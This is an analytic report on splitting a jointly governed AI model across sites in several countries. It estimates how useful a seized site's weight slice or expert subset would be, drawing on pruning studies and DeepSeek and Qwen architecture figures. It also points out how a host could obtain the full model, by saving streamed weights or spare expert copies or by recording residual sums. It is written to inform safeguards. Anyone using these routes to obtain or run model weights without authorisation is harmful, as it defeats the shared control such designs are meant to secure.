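# The usefulness of weight slices and expert subsets held at one site of a split AI model

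## How is one model split between sites, and what makes a fragment useful?

An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets their values, and running the model means multiplying an input by them, layer after layer. The largest models have too many weights to fit on one chip, so engineers already spread each model over many chips, which could sit in different countries. Several governments could then own a model jointly, with each country hosting only part of it.

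The government hosting a data centre can send in police or soldiers to seize it. That government, called the holder here, then has only the weights stored at that site. How much of a working model it has depends on how the engineers split the model. One method gives the holder a thin slice of almost every part, while another gives it a few complete parts.

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026), a note by the philosopher William MacAskill for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very capable AI, proposes that nine founding countries build AGI together: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. AGI means AI that does essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Half of the data centres would be in the US and the rest in other founding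 countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. The project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, and nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. MacAskill mainly worries that the US might seize the data centres on its territory once AGI exists. He calls the note work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong.

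The note doesn't specify how to split the model while it runs. A footnote in the newsletter edition, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing for the encrypted weights. This cryptographic method turns a secret into shares, so that an agreed number of shares can rebuild it and any smaller number reveals nothing. It protects a stored copy very well, but machines that train or run the model at normal speed need the actual weights, which must be held somewhere during that work.

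Computing on encrypted weights would avoid the problem but takes far more resources. In *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting*, Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) cite estimates that each multiplication takes more than 1,000 times the resources under homomorphic encryption, which computes on numbers that stay encrypted, and more than 24 times under secure multiparty computation, in which several parties compute on shares of each number. They ruled out both for training large networks and proposed that each party hold a different part of the unencrypted weights. In their example, Alice has the first layer and Bob has the rest, so neither can run or train the model without the other. This adds little overhead, but it has no cryptographic guarantee and protects the model only as far as Alice's part is useless without Bob's.

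### What a transformer consists of

Nearly all large language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer as a long sum, which is a useful way to think about fragments.

Software first breaks the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector called its embedding. Each layer computes an update from this vector and adds it to the vector. The running total, called the residual stream, therefore equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. It has hundreds of entries per token in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, a final matrix turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores give the probabilities for the next token.

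A layer has two blocks. The attention block comes first and contains several attention heads that work in parallel, often on just 64 or 128 dimensions each. A head moves information between tokens. For token i it computes

h(x)ᵢ = W_O Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_V xⱼ

where xⱼ is the residual stream at token j, Aᵢⱼ is the weight that the head gives to token j, and W_V and W_O are the matrices that extract the information and put it back. The feed-forward block follows. It treats each token separately and consists of hidden units, each with its own incoming and outgoing weights. A typical block has four times as many hidden units as the residual stream has entries.

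A fragment of a model can run because attention heads and hidden units contribute by addition, so a missing head only removes one term from a sum. The fragment's output may still be poor, because every later layer was trained on the full sum and now receives a different input, and the error from each layer passes into the next.

### Mixture-of-experts layers

Many recent models replace the single feed-forward block in a layer with a collection of separate ones, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. A small matrix, the router, makes the choice. In the notation of NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), the router turns the token's vector x into probabilities p(x) = softmax(W_r x), one per expert, and the layer keeps the k experts with the highest values. Its output is

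y = Σ pᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), summed over the top k experts

where Eᵢ is expert number i. This makes for models with enormous numbers of weights and modest running costs. DeepSeek-V3 has 685 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for any one token. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 128 experts in each of its 94 layers and uses eight per token.

Some models also have shared experts, which process every token whatever the router picks. According to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), shared experts handle common features of language, and routed experts handle narrower fields such as mathematics or code. The trunk, the part of the model that every token uses, consists of the shared experts, embeddings, attention, normalisation (a rescaling step) and routers.

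A mixture-of-experts model can run with experts missing. The rule in *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Markovic-Voronov, Prastakos and colleagues, 2026) is to set the router's score for each absent expert to zero, take the top k of those that remain, and rescale their weights to add up to one. Every token still gets k experts, but they may not be the ones the full model would have used. If a holder has a random quarter of the experts and the model uses eight per token, then on average two of the full model's eight are present, and other experts replace the remaining six.

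### Four ways to spread a model over machines

Engineers combine four standard methods, which *Accelerating Compound LLM Training Workloads with Maestro* (2026) and *HybridEP* (2025) define in much the same terms.

- Data parallelism puts a full copy of the model on every device. Each copy processes different data, and the devices then synchronise their updates.
- Pipeline parallelism gives each device or group of devices a run of consecutive layers.
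- Tensor parallelism cuts inside the layers, so that each device has part of every weight matrix.
- Expert parallelism distributes the experts of a mixture-of-experts model, each one complete. Tokens travel to the devices that have their selected experts, and the results travel back.

Only tensor and expert parallelism matter from here on. If each site has a full copy, the holder has the whole model, not a fragment. With a pipeline stage, the holder has some layers intact and none of the others, which is closer to what Martic and colleagues tested. Under tensor parallelism, the holder has a slice, meaning the part of every weight matrix at its site. Under expert parallelism, it has an expert subset.

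A fragment's size is measured by the share held, which is the fraction of all slices, or of all routed experts, at the holder's site. *Distributed Hybrid Parallelism for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-MoE-16B, which has 64 routed experts and two shared ones. If the model is spread over 16 chips, each chip has four routed experts and copies of both shared experts. The share held on one chip is then 4/64, or one sixteenth. The shared experts don't count towards it because every chip has them.

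Under Forethought's layout, the US would hold half the weights if they were split in proportion to computing power. The other eight founders would each hold a sixteenth if they divided the rest evenly, which the note does not require.

### Three yardsticks

A fragment can be useful in different ways. The simplest test is to run it as it is, with the missing parts set to zero or left out, and measure how well it performs.

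Another is to repair it for a tiny fraction of the original training cost and then run it. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues kept four of the eight experts in each layer of Mixtral-8x7B. The reduced model scored 12.89% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 47.61% for the full model. Adjusting the weights of the remaining experts raised the score to 28.16%. However, their method adjusts those experts to imitate the output of the complete layer, which the holder of a fragment doesn't have.

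The last measure is how much training the fragment saves someone who wants to rebuild the full model. Martic and colleagues call this task model completion and express its cost as a fraction of the original training cost, so a fragment with a value near one saves almost no training. A fragment might produce gibberish without further training and still save a good deal of the training needed to rebuild the model, so each measure has to be assessed separately.

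How useful a fragment appears depends heavily on how it is scored. Pruning papers often report perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. It is the exponential of the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens. Guessing evenly among the 151,936 tokens in Qwen3's vocabulary would give a perplexity of 151,936. *POP* (2026), a pruning paper, reports perplexity on Wikipedia text alongside accuracy scores as a sign of the pruned model's stability.

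A model's perplexity can look acceptable even after the model has lost most of its ability on other tests. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that switching off a very small set of crucial experts in the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 raised perplexity from 3.33 to 5.18, while the average score on five tests of science, mathematics and coding fell from 75.64 to 1.81. *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) cites a similar finding from an earlier benchmark, LLM-KICK, in which some pruned models lost over 97% of their accuracy on factual questions while their perplexity stayed reasonable.

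Multiple-choice tests also overstate what a fragment can do. In the usual version, the tester compares the probabilities the model gives to four options and takes the highest as its answer. A generated-answer test has the model write the answer itself. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on the same questions in both formats and in nine languages, before and after setting half of its individual weights to zero. Asked when the Azores were discovered, the intact model wrote "Around 1427". The pruned model wrote "the 15th century" but still picked the correct option from a list. As a fraction of the accuracy each format had to lose, the average drop was 0.21 for written answers and 0.05 for multiple choice.

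When a model failed only at writing the answer, the first token of the right answer had typically fallen from first to third or fourth in the model's ranking of next tokens. The knowledge was often still there, and sampling several answers or showing the model one worked example recovered part of it. This is somewhat encouraging for someone holding a fragment, but Wen and colleagues removed scattered weights rather than whole units, tested models of at most 14 billion parameters, and asked for short answers with the relevant passage supplied. The smaller Qwen3 models also lost the ability to recognise the answer.

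A model that guesses at random averages 25% on a four-option test but scores close to zero on a programming task, so a middling multiple-choice score can reflect very little ability. Scores on tests where the model must generate its own answers deserve more weight, especially for a state that wants the model to write code or do research.

### Why the evidence comes from pruning

Nobody has published the results of seizing one site of a multinational model. The nearest comparison is pruning, in which engineers remove parts of a trained model so that it takes fewer resources to run, then measure how well the rest performs. Structured pruning is the closest form because it removes whole heads, hidden units, layers or experts, the same sort of pieces that someone holding one site's weights would lack. Pruning papers usually report the fraction removed, but all the figures here give the share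 held, so a model "pruned by 75%" is listed as a 25% share.

Researchers who prune models, however, choose which experts to keep. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues first run the full model on mathematics or programming problems that it solved correctly and record the output of every layer. They then search, separately for mathematics and coding, for the experts that together best reproduce that output. With 32 of 128 experts per layer (25%), Qwen3-235B-A22B scored 91.87% on a mathematics test, compared with 97.60% for the full model. With 32 experts per layer picked at random, it scored 0.67%.

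The gap between random and chosen subsets also appears with smaller units. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) reports that Qwen3's scores on generated code and mathematics dropped to 0.61% or less when a random quarter of the hidden units inside its routed experts was zeroed, leaving 75%. With a chosen 75% of the units, the model kept 80.60–95.00%.

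The part of a model held at one site is random with respect to importance, or nearly so, because engineers assign slices and experts to sites for speed and memory. The holder cannot find out which parts matter, since that would require running the full model. Results for arbitrary parts therefore apply to the holder much better than results for parts chosen by importance, but pruning papers tend to include arbitrary parts only as a baseline to beat. The published results also cover a limited range of shares. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues stopped at 25% of the experts in models with 128 experts per layer, because even well-chosen subsets got much worse below that, so their results do not cover the sixteenth that a smaller founder might hold.

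Pruners also work on finished models, whereas a government might well seize its site during training. The fragment would then come from a model that was not yet fully capable, and nobody has measured whether losing most of its parts harms such a model more or less than a finished one. The holder would also get gradients and optimiser states because, as NVIDIA's engineers point out, the chips must keep these in memory during training along with the weights. Optimiser states, the running statistics that determine the size of each update, don't help to run a fragment, but they could help the holder to continue training it.

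## What exactly is in a slice, and what is in a set of experts?

Most tensor parallelism follows a scheme from NVIDIA. Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019), in *Megatron-LM*, used it to train a transformer of 8.3 billion parameters, with each chip computing one eighth of every layer. It is easiest to follow in the feed-forward block, which has two matrices. The first, A, turns the residual stream x into one value per hidden unit. The second, B, turns those values into the block's output:

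y = f(xA) B

Here f is the activation function, a simple curve that acts on each hidden unit's value separately. Each column of A contains the incoming weights of one hidden unit, and the matching row of B contains the same unit's outgoing weights. Shoeybi and colleagues cut A by columns and B by rows, at the same places, so every hidden unit stays in one piece. With two sites the formula becomes

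y = f(xA₁) B₁ + f(xA₂) B₂

Each site computes one of the two terms, called a partial sum. The sites then exchange and add their partial sums, and the total is exactly what an undivided model would have computed.

### A small example

In this example, a block has two inputs, four hidden units and two outputs. Its activation function f turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Shoeybi and colleagues used GeLU, a smoother version. Site A holds units 1 and 2, and site B holds units 3 and 4. The input is x = (2, 1), and the weights are invented.

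| Unit | Site | Incoming weights | Value before f | Value after f | Outgoing weights | Contribution to the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | (1, −1) | (3, −3) |
| 2 | A | (1, −3) | −1 | 0 | (2, 1) | (0, 0) |
| 3 | B | (0, 2) | 2 | 2 | (−1, 2) | (−2, 4) |
| 4 | B | (2, −3) | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

Site A's partial sum is (3, −3) and site B's is (−1, 5), so the block's output is (2, 2). Adding this to the residual stream takes it from (2, 1) to (4, 3). If site A ran alone, its stream would go to (5, −2).

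Site A's hidden units 1 and 2 take the same values as in the full model, because all their incoming weights are present and the input is intact. The only error is that the sum is missing two terms, which makes every value drift from the next layer on.

The attention block divides in the same way. Shoeybi and colleagues cut the matrices that produce queries, keys and values by columns, so that each attention head sits on one chip, and cut the output matrix by rows. A slice is therefore a complete transformer with the original number of layers and a residual stream of the original width, but fewer heads and fewer hidden units in each layer. A holder can load and run it in ordinary software, though it may not perform well.

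This property is a side effect of reducing communication. Engineers could have cut the matrix A by rows, so that each site had the weights from some of the inputs to all of the hidden units. In the example, site A would then compute (2, 2, 0, 4) for the four units and site B would compute (1, −3, 2, −3). The sites would have to add these results to get the correct sum, (3, −1, 2, 1), before applying f. If each site applied f first, the total would be (3, 2, 2, 4) instead of the correct (3, 0, 2, 1). Shoeybi and colleagues avoided this cut because it needs an extra exchange between chips in the middle of the block.

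### Embeddings and copied parts

Shoeybi and colleagues divide the embedding table by vocabulary, so each chip has the complete vectors for some tokens and none for the rest. GPT-2, which their larger model resembled, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a site with half of the table would have vectors for about 25,000 of them.

A holder that ran such a slice would feed zeros into the first layer wherever the text contained a token from another site. Their models also use the same table to score the next token, so the holder's model could only write tokens from its own half. Tokenisers often number common fragments first, so the damage would depend a good deal on which range of numbers a site received. This damage is easy to underrate because pruning leaves the vocabulary intact, so pruning results don't include it. A project could avoid it by giving every site a full copy of the table,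 which is small compared with the rest of a large model, but each slice would then be more useful to anyone who seized it.

Every chip has a full copy of the normalisation parameters, because they are tiny and copying them is more efficient than sending results between chips. Each chip also keeps its own running copy of the residual stream, since it receives the complete sum after each block. A host that secretly recorded these sums as the model ran would have the true output of every block for real text, which is more than a slice alone would give it.

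### Layouts that cut the residual stream as well

With many chips, engineers often cut each matrix in both directions. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (Pope, Douglas and colleagues, Google, 2022) gives the example of a model with a residual stream of 1,024 entries and 4,096 hidden units, split across 64 chips. Cutting by hidden units alone would give each chip 64 complete units. Pope and colleagues instead cut the stream four ways and the hidden units 16 ways, so each chip holds a 256-by-256 block.

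Both layouts give a chip 65,536 weights of the first matrix, but in the two-way layout these are a quarter of the incoming weights of 256 hidden units, so the chip has no complete unit. Similarly, in the small example, a chip with only the weights from the first input to units 1 and 2 would compute 2 and 2, while the true values are 3 and −1. Pope and colleagues mark such numbers as partial sums, which the chips must add up "before the result is meaningful". No chip has a full copy of the residual stream either.

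One of these blocks doesn't work as a network in practice. Someone could multiply its pieces together as though they formed a network 256 entries wide, but none of the hidden units would have the same value as in the full model. This is true even in the first layer, where a Megatron-style slice produces only correct values.

A site has many chips, though, so what its holder has depends on where the border between sites runs. Suppose a site has 16 of the 64 chips in this example. If those chips together store all the weights of 1,024 hidden units, the holder has an ordinary slice with a quarter of the units. If they instead store a quarter of the weights of each of the 4,096 units, the holding is the same size but contains only fragments of every unit. Pope and colleagues calculate that the two-way cut reduces communication once a model runs on more than about 16 chips, so engineers have a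 reason to use it inside a site even when the border between sites leaves hidden units whole.

Pope and colleagues also describe layouts in which chips send each other weights. When chips process a very large batch of text at once, the intermediate results take up more space than the weights, so it takes less communication to keep the results in place and send the weights. In the most extreme version, every chip receives all the weights of a layer just before it needs them. This was also their most efficient setting, in which PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, reached 76% of the chips' theoretical speed. If sites in different countries ran a model this way, each would repeatedly receive the entire model, and a host that wanted a copy would only have to save it. A project that relies on splitting weights would need to rule out this layout between sites.

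### Counting the weights in an expert subset

Expert parallelism keeps each expert whole, so an expert subset is simpler to describe than a slice. The main question is how much of the model is in the experts and how much is in the trunk, which a site normally has in full. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives nearly all the numbers needed to calculate this split for one large open model.

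DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers and a residual stream of 7,168 entries. The first three layers have ordinary feed-forward blocks, and the other 58 each have 256 routed experts and one shared expert. An expert has 2,048 hidden units and three matrices, because two sets of incoming weights produce two values for each hidden unit and the expert multiplies them together. So

- one expert has 3 × 7,168 × 2,048 = 44.0 million weights
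- one layer's routed experts have 256 × 44.0 million = 11.3 billion
- all routed experts have 58 × 11.3 billion = 653.9 billion

DeepSeek reports 671 billion parameters in total, which leaves about 17 billion for the trunk. (Counts of 685 billion include an extra module that predicts a second token ahead.) The trunk's parameters can also be added up directly. Modular's *max.pipelines.architectures.deepseekV3_modulev3*, the documentation of a program that runs the model, gives the missing settings: a vocabulary of 129,280 tokens, separate tables for reading and writing them, and 18,432 hidden units in each of the first three feed-forward blocks.

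| Part of the trunk | Billions of weights |
|---|---|
| Attention, 61 layers | 11.41 |
| Shared experts, 58 layers | 2.55 |
| Input and output embeddings | 1.85 |
| Ordinary feed-forward blocks, 3 layers | 1.19 |
| Routers, 58 layers | 0.11 |
| Total | 17.1 |

The two methods agree. The trunk is only 2.5% of the weights, but it makes up nearly half of the weights used for any given token. The model uses eight routed experts per layer for each token, or 8 × 44.0 million × 58 = 20.4 billion weights. Adding the trunk gives about 37.5 billion, close to the 37 billion DeepSeek reports. Under plain expert parallelism, the holder has the whole trunk, whatever its share of the experts.

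The table below converts shares into weights. The last column gives the weights a holder would have if engineers had instead divided all of DeepSeek-V3 by tensor parallelism. It leaves out the small copied parts.

| Share held | Routed experts per layer | Their weights | Experts plus trunk | Slice of the same share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 128 | 327 billion | 344 billion | 336 billion |
| 1/4 | 64 | 163 billion | 181 billion | 168 billion |
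| 1/16 | 16 | 41 billion | 58 billion | 42 billion |

The trunk hardly changes the count for large shares, but for a one-sixteenth share, which a smaller founder might hold under Forethought's layout, it makes up 30% of what the holder has.

### Do newer models have the same proportions?

DeepSeek released two successors in 2026 and described them in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion per token. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion and uses 49 billion.

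V4-Flash has 43 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 entries, according to *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026), a study of the released weights. The default settings in NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.models.deepseek_v4.config* match these figures and specify 256 routed experts per layer, each with 2,048 hidden units. With these settings, each expert has 25.2 million weights, and all the experts together have 277 billion, or 97.5% of the model's weights. The proportion in DeepSeek-V3 is the same.

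For V4-Pro, SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists 384 routed experts per layer, 3,072 hidden units in each and a residual stream of 7,168. A user's copy of the configuration file on the model-sharing site Hugging Face gives the same values and 61 layers. That makes 66.1 million weights per expert and 1,547 billion in all the routed experts. The published total is too heavily rounded to find the trunk by subtraction, but the trunk can be estimated from the 49 billion weights in use per token. Six experts in each of 61 layers account for about 24 billion of these, which leaves a trunk of around 25 billion. On this estimate, the routed experts hold about 98% of V4-Pro's weights, and a quarter of them plus the trunk comes to roughly 410 billion weights.

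A holder wouldn't need much hardware to run that quarter of V4-Pro. DeepSeek stores V4's routed experts at half a byte per weight, so the quarter would take up about 220 gigabytes, well within the memory of one server with eight modern AI chips.

V4 also changes the residual stream. Each layer still reads a vector of the usual width, but it mixes that vector from four parallel streams, in proportions that the model computes from the streams' current contents. The experts stay the same size, so the count above holds. But missing experts change the values in the streams, which also changes the mixing in later layers and gives errors another way to spread.

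### Running a model with most of its experts missing

The holder of an expert subset has to make the router skip the absent experts, as pruning researchers do. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Huawei's cloud service does this when a chip fails and the experts on it are lost. If no spare copies exist, the software can mask the missing experts in the router and use the next-best ones. Li and colleagues intended this for the loss of one thirty-second of the experts, whereas a holder with a quarter of them would be doing it with three quarters missing.

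Suppose a layer has six experts and uses two per token, and the router gives them scores of 0.9, 0.4, 0.7, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 for one token. The full model uses experts 1 and 3. DeepSeek-V3 divides each chosen score by the sum of the chosen scores, so their outputs get weights of 0.56 and 0.44. If a holder has only experts 2, 4 and 5, it masks the others, and the router picks experts 2 and 5, whose weights after the division are 0.57 and 0.43. These two experts are poor matches for the token, but their outputs enter the residual stream with the same total weight as those of experts 1 and 3, because the division always makes the weights sum to 1.

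The holder can at least see when this happens. The router is in the trunk and has one row of weights for every expert, including the absent ones, so it still produces all 256 scores. In the first layers that use experts, these scores show which experts the full model would have picked. In later layers the scores are less reliable, because the residual stream has already drifted from the full model's.

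During training, DeepSeek gave each expert in DeepSeek-V3 a bias, a number that the model adds to the expert's score when it selects the top eight, to stop busy experts from receiving too many tokens. Because these biases can be negative, a missing expert might still be selected if its score is only set to zero before the biases are added. The mask has to exclude missing experts after that step.

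In training, DeepSeek also spread each layer's experts over eight servers, 32 to each, and let each token visit at most four of them. The settings that Modular lists contain the same limit, with eight groups and at most four per token. If a site hosts exactly one of these groups, it has on average one of the eight experts that the full model would choose for a token, the same as with any random eighth of the experts. But on average at most half of the tokens visit any one group, so at least half find none of their chosen experts at the site, and the others find an average of two or more. The holder would also have to drop the limit, because otherwise the model might pick four groups that are all missing. V4 no longer restricts how many servers a token may visit.

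If a site holds only a small share of the experts, the router may have to use all of them for every token. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, a sixteenth of a layer's experts is eight, the number the model uses per token. With that share of each layer, every token would go through the same eight experts in a given layer, and the router would only set how much each one counts.

Masking fails in the first few layers of the V4 models. DeepSeek replaced the ordinary feed-forward blocks there with experts chosen by hash routing, in which a fixed formula assigns experts to each token by its vocabulary number. This routing produces no scores, so there is no next-best expert. V4-Pro has three such layers, according to the copied configuration file. If the formula assigns six experts per token, as the routers do elsewhere, then in each such layer a holder with a random quarter of the experts has none of the six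 for about 18% of the vocabulary, and a holder with a sixteenth has none for about 68%. A given token loses the same experts every time it occurs. The holder could send those tokens to some other expert or let only the shared expert process them, but the model provides no basis for choosing between these options.

### When attention and experts are on separate machines

So far the holder has had the trunk plus some experts, which is the case when every machine runs both attention and experts. Li and colleagues also describe a design in which some chips run only attention and others run only experts, so that engineers can expand each group separately. Each attention chip has a complete copy of the attention weights, and the experts are divided among the remaining chips.

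If a site had only expert machines, the holder could have hundreds of billions of weights but no working model. An expert takes a vector of several thousand numbers and returns another. The holder would have no way to turn text into those vectors or the results back into text, and no attention to connect tokens with one another. If a site had just a few of DeepSeek-V3's attention machines, the holder would have most of a 17-billion-weight trunk, from which it could build something that reads and writes text, even if badly.

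So under this design, a site's share of the experts, or even of all the weights, is a very poor guide to what it can do. Whether the site has any attention machines matters more, and one is about as useful as a hundred.

The shared expert may also be on only some of the chips that serve a model. When DeepSeek serves V3 to users, it treats the shared expert as a routed expert that every token uses. To generate text, it uses groups of 320 chips, with one expert per layer on each chip. Of these, 64 chips hold shared experts and spare copies of busy experts. A site that hosted part of such a group could have all of the attention weights but lack the shared expert.

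### Duplicate copies of busy experts

Some experts receive far more tokens than others, and the chips that hold them become a bottleneck, so DeepSeek duplicates those experts. For the step that reads the user's text, it spreads each layer's 256 experts over 32 chips, eight to a chip, and then adds a copy of one busy expert to each chip. It measures the load on its live service and periodically updates which experts it duplicates, for example every ten minutes.

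A site with a quarter of those chips would hold 64 experts per layer plus up to eight duplicates. If all eight were copies of experts from other sites, its share would rise from 25% to 28%. DeepSeek also says it is exploring a scheme that puts 16 experts on each chip and runs only nine at a time, which could double the site's holding.

Duplicates add only a few experts to a subset, but they are the only part of it that engineers picked for a reason related to use, by watching the complete model at work. However, how often tokens use an expert is not the same as how much the model depends on it, and the choice reflects whatever users were asking at the time.

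Spare copies of experts also exist because hardware fails, and splitting a model between countries conflicts with the usual engineering response to failures. In *Surviving Partial Rank Failures in Wide Expert-Parallel MoE Inference*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) reject masking, arguing that a model with an unreachable expert is no longer the intended model. Their system instead looks for a copy already on a working chip, then moves experts between chips, and as a last resort reloads them from the servers' ordinary memory. After one chip failed, service resumed within 11 seconds, compared with 348 seconds for a full restart.

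Operators will want the model to keep running when a site drops out. But if each site kept spare copies of the other sites' experts in ordinary memory or on disk, a holder that searched the servers would find experts that had never run there, possibly all of the model's experts. One of Li and colleagues' recovery methods also reloads experts from disk. To prevent this, a multinational project would have to limit each site's spares to that site's own experts, or encrypt the others, and accept that the model stops when a site drops out.

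### Slices and experts combined

Engineers often use tensor and expert parallelism together. When DeepSeek serves V3, it divides attention among four chips and spreads the experts over 32 or 320. The recommended command in *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, vLLM's guide to running that model with its open-source software, sets tensor parallelism to eight and turns on expert parallelism.

This usually doesn't change what a site holds. DeepSeek's system divides attention among groups of four chips, and each of the 80 groups in its 320 chips has the same attention weights, so any site with at least one whole group has all of attention. A site would have just some of the heads only if it held part of a group and no whole one. Huawei's service doesn't divide attention, and Li and colleagues list as one benefit that a failed chip then leaves no "unusable attention weight shards" behind. They mean that the remaining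 shards of a broken group can't do their job in the full model. They didn't try running the leftover heads as a smaller network.

Engineers could also slice the experts themselves. None of these systems does that, though Huawei's comes close by dividing the ordinary feed-forward blocks in V3's first layers among four chips. If a chip in such a group fails, the software sends the tokens to another group with the same weights. Slicing the experts four ways would give each site 512 of the 2,048 hidden units in each of V3's 256 experts per layer, or 11 million weights from each expert.

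A holder of that slice would have about as many expert weights as a holder of 64 complete experts, but the errors would differ. With complete experts, the router often has to send a token to the wrong ones, but each expert that runs gives its full output. With sliced experts, the router can choose the right ones, at least while the residual stream is still close to normal, but each gives only a quarter of its sum.

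## How well does a slice work on its own?

A one-in-N slice contains 1/N of the attention heads and hidden units in every layer, each of them complete. Running it alone is the same as running a model pruned to an arbitrary 1/N of the heads and units in each layer, except that the slice may also lack part of the embedding table, which pruned models keep.

Most pruning methods choose which parts of a model to keep, often keeping more of some layers than others. Their best results are therefore a rough upper limit on how well a slice of the same size can work. The limit is rough because pruning methods vary widely in quality, and a slice could by luck work better than a model pruned by a poor method.

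### Removing attention heads

Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026), in *Magnitude Profile Pruning*, removed heads but no hidden units from several models, keeping the heads with unusually large weights. They then measured perplexity, where lower is better, on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. OPT-6.7B, a Meta model from 2022, scored 18.5 with 87.5% of its heads, 27.9 with 75% and 152 with 50%. Two rival methods scored 406 and 2,034 with 50%. The paper lists no scores for the intact models, but in other pruning studies intact models of about this size score between 6 and 10 on Wikipedia text. Half of the heads make up only 7–16% of a model's weights, so removing a small share of the weights did a lot of damage.

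Which heads are missing matters more than how many, and a holder does not choose which heads it gets. Llama-3-8B scored 47.9 (lower is better) with half of its heads under the best selection method and 1,608 with 87.5% of them under the worst. Under one method, Mistral-7B improved from 93.6 to 13.3 when the share of heads held fell from 87.5% to 75%, because the method had picked different heads.

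Some attention heads contribute very little. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the requirement that the weights a head spreads over earlier tokens add up to one, even when none of those tokens is relevant. Many heads, especially in later layers, put the surplus weight on the marker that opens every text, and removing such heads barely changes the result. When Sok and colleagues removed the heads that did this most, the perplexity of Google's Gemma-3-4B rose from 10.2 to 11.3 with 87.5% of its heads left and to 16.0 with 75% left. The perplexity of the larger Gemma-3-12B rose from 10.2 to 13.6 with 75% left.

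In the same study, when Sok and colleagues instead removed the eighth of the heads with the smallest weights, accuracy on the GSM8K school mathematics problems fell from 71.5% to 4.0% in Gemma-3-12B, from 86.1% to 1.7% in Qwen3-4B, and from 49.1% to zero in Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy on trivia questions fell much less, from 70.4% to 51.7% in Llama-3.1-8B. Losing heads seems to harm knowledge less than multi-step reasoning.

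### Random heads and random hidden units

Few experiments remove heads or hidden units at random, which is the closest match to a slice. In the most useful one, *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) trained a set of on-off switches to find heads that a model could lose without harm. They then removed the same number of heads at random, five times per model, and averaged the results. They tested the models on perplexity on Wikipedia text and on LAMBADA, in which the model has to predict the last word of a passage.

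| Model | Share of heads held | Test | Intact | Random heads | Chosen heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 39% | Perplexity | 10.1 | 146.8 | 9.2 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 61% | Perplexity | 7.6 | 18.3 | 7.3 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 63% | Perplexity | 6.9 | 17.2 | 6.7 |
| GPT-2-XL | 54% | Last word correct | 61% | 20% | 61% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 76% | Last word correct | 75% | 36% | 75% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 76% | Last word correct | 78% | 41% | 78% |

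A model that keeps only chosen heads loses no accuracy on the kind of text used to choose them. Removing just a quarter of the heads at random roughly halves the accuracy. These models kept all their hidden units, so a slice with the same share of heads would do worse.

Pythia-6.9B, keeping only a random 63% of its heads, still completed about 4,900 of 20,000 memorised passages word for word. These counts may contain errors, because the figures for GPT-2-XL under random removal are identical for two different numbers of heads, which looks like a copying mistake.

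*GatePrune* (2025) uses a harsher random baseline that removes whole attention layers. Removing a few carefully chosen layers barely raised perplexity, while random removal raised it to the hundreds or thousands. A slice never loses a whole attention layer, so this result probably overstates the damage from slicing.

The evidence on hidden units is mixed. Santacroce, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters In The Structured Pruning of Generative Language Models?*, removed feed-forward units from GPT-type models and found that random removal did about as well as the best established methods on several text-generation tasks. They think the established methods tend to keep units that duplicate one another. This is good news for a holder, but one of the methods compared, movement pruning, picks units by how their weights change during further training, so the result may apply more to slices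 that the holder retrains than to slices run as they are. In the Qwen3 result mentioned earlier, by contrast, losing a random quarter of the experts' hidden units ruined the model's code and mathematics.

Hidden units also differ in which skills they support. In *Dissecting Language Models*, Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) removed the units that mattered most for code. In OPT-6.7B, this could reduce accuracy on code by about 80% while reducing accuracy on general text by 20%. An arbitrary half of the units will include only some of those that a given skill depends on.

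### Removing heads and hidden units together

A slice is missing both attention heads and hidden units. In *Prune, Update and Trim*, Coello de Portugal Mecke, Hanika and Schmidt-Thieme (2026) removed both, leaving as little as 1% of the parameters, far less than most pruning studies leave. They report these perplexities on Wikipedia text:

| Model | Intact | 50% of parameters held | 25% held |
|---|---|---|---|
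| Qwen3-0.6B | 21.0 | 108 | 1,441 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.8 | 66 | 885 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.8 | 41 | 309 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.7 | 28 | 164 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.6 | 18 | 125 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.6 | 15 | 45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 39 | 163 |

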